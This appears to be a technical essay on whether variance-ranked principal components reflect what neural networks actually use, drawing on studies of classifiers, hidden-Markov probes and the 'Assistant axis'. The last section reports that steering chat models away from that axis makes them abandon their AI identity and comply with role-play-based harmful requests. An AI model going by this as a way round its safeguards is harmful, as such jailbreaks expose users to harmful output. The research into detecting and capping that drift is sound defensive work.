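A component contributes its variance times its squared sensitivity, so ranking by variance alone gives the right order under the following conditions:

- The output is about equally sensitive to every component.
- The effects of the components add up, as in Lewontin's one exception.
- No small group of tokens with huge activations supplies most of the variance.
- The sample resembles the inputs that the researcher cares about.

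Even then, the agreement concerns changes of the size that occur naturally. It would not have predicted what statins do.

Variance can still rank components correctly when their sensitivities are unequal. If sensitivities differ by at most a factor of $r$, then any two components whose variances differ by more than a factor of $r^2$ are ranked in the order of their contributions to the output. With $r = 3$, a component with over nine times the variance of another must also contribute more to the output. In the two-component example $r$ is 30, so the variances would have to differ by more than a factor of 900 to guarantee the right order, but they differ by a factor of 100. It's unclear how large $r$ is in practice. On GPT-2, Salfati's averages over tokens give a value near 1, while Olmo and colleagues' results give values as high as 1,000.

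### Does training make sensitivity follow variance?

The rankings also agree if the output is more sensitive to the high-variance components, because both factors then favour the same ones. Ziyin, Chuang and colleagues (2024), in *Formation of Representations in Neural Networks*, give a reason to expect this. In their account, noise in the gradients keeps expanding the activations during training, while weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, keeps contracting them. When the two balance, the covariance matrix of the activations should be proportional to the matrix $G$ of averaged gradient products, here for the gradient of the loss. A component with variance $\lambda_j$ then has a mean squared slope of $c\lambda_j$ for some constant $c$, and it contributes

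$$\lambda_j \times c\lambda_j = c\lambda_j^2.$$

A component with ten times the variance would contribute a hundred times as much, so ranking components by variance would put them in the right order and, if anything, understate the lead of the top ones. Ziyin and colleagues add that studying a layer's largest principal components would be unreasonable without some link of this kind between variance and contribution.

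The correlation between the two matrices' entries measured how well they matched. In ResNet-18, an image classifier, it passed 0.7 early in training and kept rising. In a six-layer language model with 100 million parameters, the correlation for the attention heads' outputs was clearly higher than the random baseline of 0.14. The eigenvalues of the covariance matrix grew as the cube of those of $G$ in the language model's first layer and as the square in its second. If the eigenvectors also match, contributions in these layers are proportional to $\lambda^{4/3}$ and $\lambda^{3/2}$ respectively, so ranking directions by variance still gives the same order as ranking them by contribution.

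There are several reasons not to lean on this too heavily. The theory covers only fully connected layers, and the match was weaker in early layers than in late ones. Ziyin and colleagues also rescaled every activation and gradient to length one before comparing them, because the match was strongest that way, and they suspect that rare outliers otherwise disturb it. And the largest directions dominate a correlation of matrix entries, much as they dominate CKA, so a high score is weak evidence that any particular small direction is unimportant. The networks that learned to copy one bit and compute a parity are a counterexample of sorts, since their outputs were more sensitive to the feature with less variance. (The comparison is loose, because the gradient of the loss also depends on how wrong the network's answers still are.)

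*Representation Alignment in Neural Networks* (2021), which defines alignment in its own way, likewise found that it emerges from training and is higher in later layers. Higher alignment was associated with better transfer to similar tasks and worse transfer to dissimilar ones, which is a hint that the structure training creates is suited to the training task.

Ziyin and colleagues propose six proportional relations between the activations, gradients and weights on either side of a layer. If all six held exactly, every direction with any variance would have the same amount. Variance would then separate the directions a network uses from those it doesn't, but could not rank the used directions. The activations just before a classifier's output come close to this pattern.

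### The last layer of a classifier

In *On the Relationship Between Representation Geometry and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, Yadav (2026) trained two ResNets and a DenseNet to classify images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. In each network, the leading 14 to 16 principal components held 95% of the variance in the activations of the layer before the output, out of 512 components in the ResNets and more in the DenseNet. Projecting the activations onto only these leading components changed accuracy by at most 0.06 percentage points.

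The results for ResNet18 are more revealing when fewer components remain:

| Components kept | Variance kept | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 48 | 99% | −0.03 |
| 16 | 95% | −0.02 |
| 9 | 90% | −0.05 |
| 8 | 80% | −3.02 |
| 7 | 70% | −5.18 |

In a ten-class classifier whose final layer has 512 coordinates, we should expect nine directions in that layer to affect the answer. The network's last step is a linear map from the 512 coordinates to ten scores, and the winning class depends only on the differences between the scores. Ten scores have nine independent differences, so at most nine independent directions can affect which class wins.

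Training then puts the variance in those directions. It separates the classes by moving their average activations apart, and the averages of ten classes span at most nine dimensions around their centre. Late in training, the activations within each class also move closer to the class average, a pattern called *neural collapse*. Ziyin and colleagues prove that neural collapse is equivalent to their six relations for a classifier that fits its training data perfectly and meets a further condition on its gradients. With complete collapse, all the variance would be divided equally among the nine directions that matter. In ResNet18, each of the nine held very roughly a tenth of the variance.

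Components can keep the same order by variance even when their shares change greatly. Yadav also added random noise to ResNet18's activations at this layer. At the highest noise level he reports, accuracy fell by only 1.5 points, but the variance spread across many more components. He measures this spread by the *effective dimension*, $(\sum_j\lambda_j)^2/\sum_j\lambda_j^2$, which equals 9 when nine components share all the variance equally. It rose from 9.8 to 229. If the noise was equally strong in all 512 coordinates, the nine leading components' share fell from about 90% to about 15%, but they remained the leading nine. The DenseNet was much less robust, losing 76 points of accuracy at the same noise level.

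If the number of classes determines how many dimensions a classifier needs, text classifiers with only two or three classes should need even fewer. Among eight models that Yadav trained to label text as positive or negative, the most accurate had an effective dimension of 1.3, and the best of four models on a three-class task had 1.9. The effective dimension matches the number of classes only roughly, since another set of CIFAR-10 networks in the same paper had values between 1.9 and 4.2.

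This reasoning does not apply to GPT-2, which chooses among about 50,000 tokens with 768 dimensions. Its scores have far more independent differences than the layer has dimensions, so the count does not show that any direction is unimportant. A middle layer must also carry all the information that later layers use, which may be why Quemy could compress one only by half.

### Sequences with a hidden state

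Variance can still work well in a language model if the inputs are narrow enough. Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, gave Qwen3-1.7B sequences from *hidden Markov models*. A hidden Markov model has a hidden state that changes at random with fixed probabilities, and at each step it emits a symbol whose probabilities depend on the state. Someone who sees only the symbols can't be sure of the state but can hold a *belief*, which is a probability for each possible state. The best prediction of the next symbol depends on that belief.

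Dai and colleagues calculated the correct belief at each step and trained linear probes to predict it from the leading principal components of the model's 2,048-dimensional activations. Adding components improved the probes up to about 64 to 128, but hardly at all after that. The probes needed more components when the symbols were noisier and in the middle layers, where the belief was spread over more directions than in the early and late layers.

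Dai and colleagues intervened on only the eight leading components. They chose pairs of sequences whose most likely hidden states differed and copied the eight coordinates from one run into the other. In the later layers, this shifted the model's prediction towards the one that the copied belief implies. Eight random directions would carry, on average, only 0.4% of the squared difference between two activations, so the success is decent evidence that the leading components matter. It is not evidence that the other 2,040 matter less, because they did not test copying those.

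The set-up largely meets the conditions for agreement. The sequences contained at most eight different symbols and had no topics or grammar, so little could vary that was irrelevant to the next symbol. The sample started at the fourth symbol, which excluded the first token and any massive activations on it.

Even here, the model sometimes did not use a property that was easy to read from the leading components. When the state changed slowly and the symbols were noisy, eight components were enough to read a cruder prediction based on the last symbol alone, but changing that prediction had essentially no effect on the output. In the same setting, the correct belief was readable in the first three layers, yet copying it there had no effect. Copying the entire activation there also failed, so the choice of components did not explain the failure. Later layers could presumably rebuild the belief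 from the preceding tokens, since replacing several earlier activations together often did change the prediction. In another model, OLMo-2-1B, the belief was readable but no intervention worked.

Variance may be a better guide than readability to what an ablation will do. Lee, Shu and Xiong (2026) report in *Compositional Unalignment* that the spread of activations along a direction predicts the effect of removing it, while detection accuracy does not. However, many of the largest effects came with incoherent output.

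### Choosing what varies

A researcher can also build a set of inputs in which the property of interest is nearly the only thing that varies. Take pairs of sentences that differ only in tense, and let $x_i^+$ and $x_i^-$ be the activations for the past and present versions of sentence $i$. Subtracting one from the other removes everything the two sentences share:

$$x_i^+ - x_i^- = \Delta + e_i.$$

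Here $\Delta$ is the average effect of tense on the activation, and $e_i$ is the part specific to that sentence. Suppose that tense accounts for 1 unit of variance out of 100 in an ordinary corpus where half the sentences are in the past tense. The squared length of $\Delta$ is then 4. If the $e_i$ have a total variance of 0.5, tense accounts for $4/4.5$, or 89%, of the average squared difference, compared with 1% of the variance in the corpus, even though the network and the feature are the same.

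PCA normally begins by subtracting the mean. The mean of these differences is $\Delta$, so this step removes $\Delta$ and leaves only the variation in $e_i$. To avoid this, the researcher has to skip the step or reverse the order of half the pairs at random.

This design is much closer to what the analysis of variance was made for. In a trial of seeds and fertilisers, the experimenter assigns fertilisers to plots at random so that the better soil doesn't systematically go to one of them. Differences in average yield are then effects of the fertiliser. Lewontin's complaint was about data in which nobody had assigned anything. But the share still depends on the experimenter's choices, and 89% mostly measures how well matched the pairs are. Also, the experimenter assigned the tense of the sentence, not the activation. The design therefore supports the claim that tense changes the activation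 along $\Delta$, but testing whether that change affects the output requires intervening on the activation.

### The Assistant axis

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, took both steps. They instructed three open chat models to play 275 roles, such as a consultant, a jester and a ghost. In each role, a model answered the same 240 questions under five different instructions, giving 1,200 responses per role. The researchers discarded responses in which the model had not taken on the role, averaged the activations over the remaining responses for each role, and applied PCA to the averages. Because the questions were the same for every role, averaging removed most of the variation in subject matter.

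The first component ran from fantastical characters, such as bards and ghosts, to roles like reviewer and consultant. It ordered the roles in nearly the same way in all three models, with correlations above 0.92. The researchers also projected the models' ordinary behaviour as an AI assistant, which was not among the roles, onto the components. It landed within 3% of the consultant end of the range on the first component, and well inside the range on the next nine. So the first component set apart a behaviour that was not in the data used to compute it.

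Lu and colleagues used a slightly different direction for most of their experiments, the average activation of the default assistant minus the average over the roles, which they call the Assistant axis. They repeated the main tests with the first component itself. Pushing the activations away from the assistant end made the models more willing to drop their identity as an AI and claim another, and pushing towards it made them less likely to comply with harmful requests that relied on role-play. Both effects were similar to those of the Assistant axis.

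A subtler intervention changes an activation only when its coordinate along a chosen direction falls below a threshold. With the Assistant axis, this cut harmful responses by nearly 60% without lowering scores on four tests of ability, but the reduction was smaller with the first component. The cosine similarity between the two directions was at least 0.71 in the middle layers, so they may share only about half of their squared length. In a fourth model, Llama 3.1 70B, the first component did not clearly separate assistant-like roles from the rest, and steering the base model along it gave ambiguous results.

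The assistant direction was the first principal component because of how the researchers chose the inputs. On ordinary chats, the role components together accounted for only 19–34% of the variance, and most of the rest probably reflects the content and syntax of the replies. A PCA of those chats might well have ranked the assistant direction far lower, although steering along it would have had the same effect.

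Lu and colleagues recommend the difference of averages for other models, because the first component may not mean the same thing there. Someone who already knows which contrast matters can compute that difference directly, without ranking anything by variance. PCA was useful earlier, when the researchers had hundreds of roles and did not yet know which difference between them to look for.
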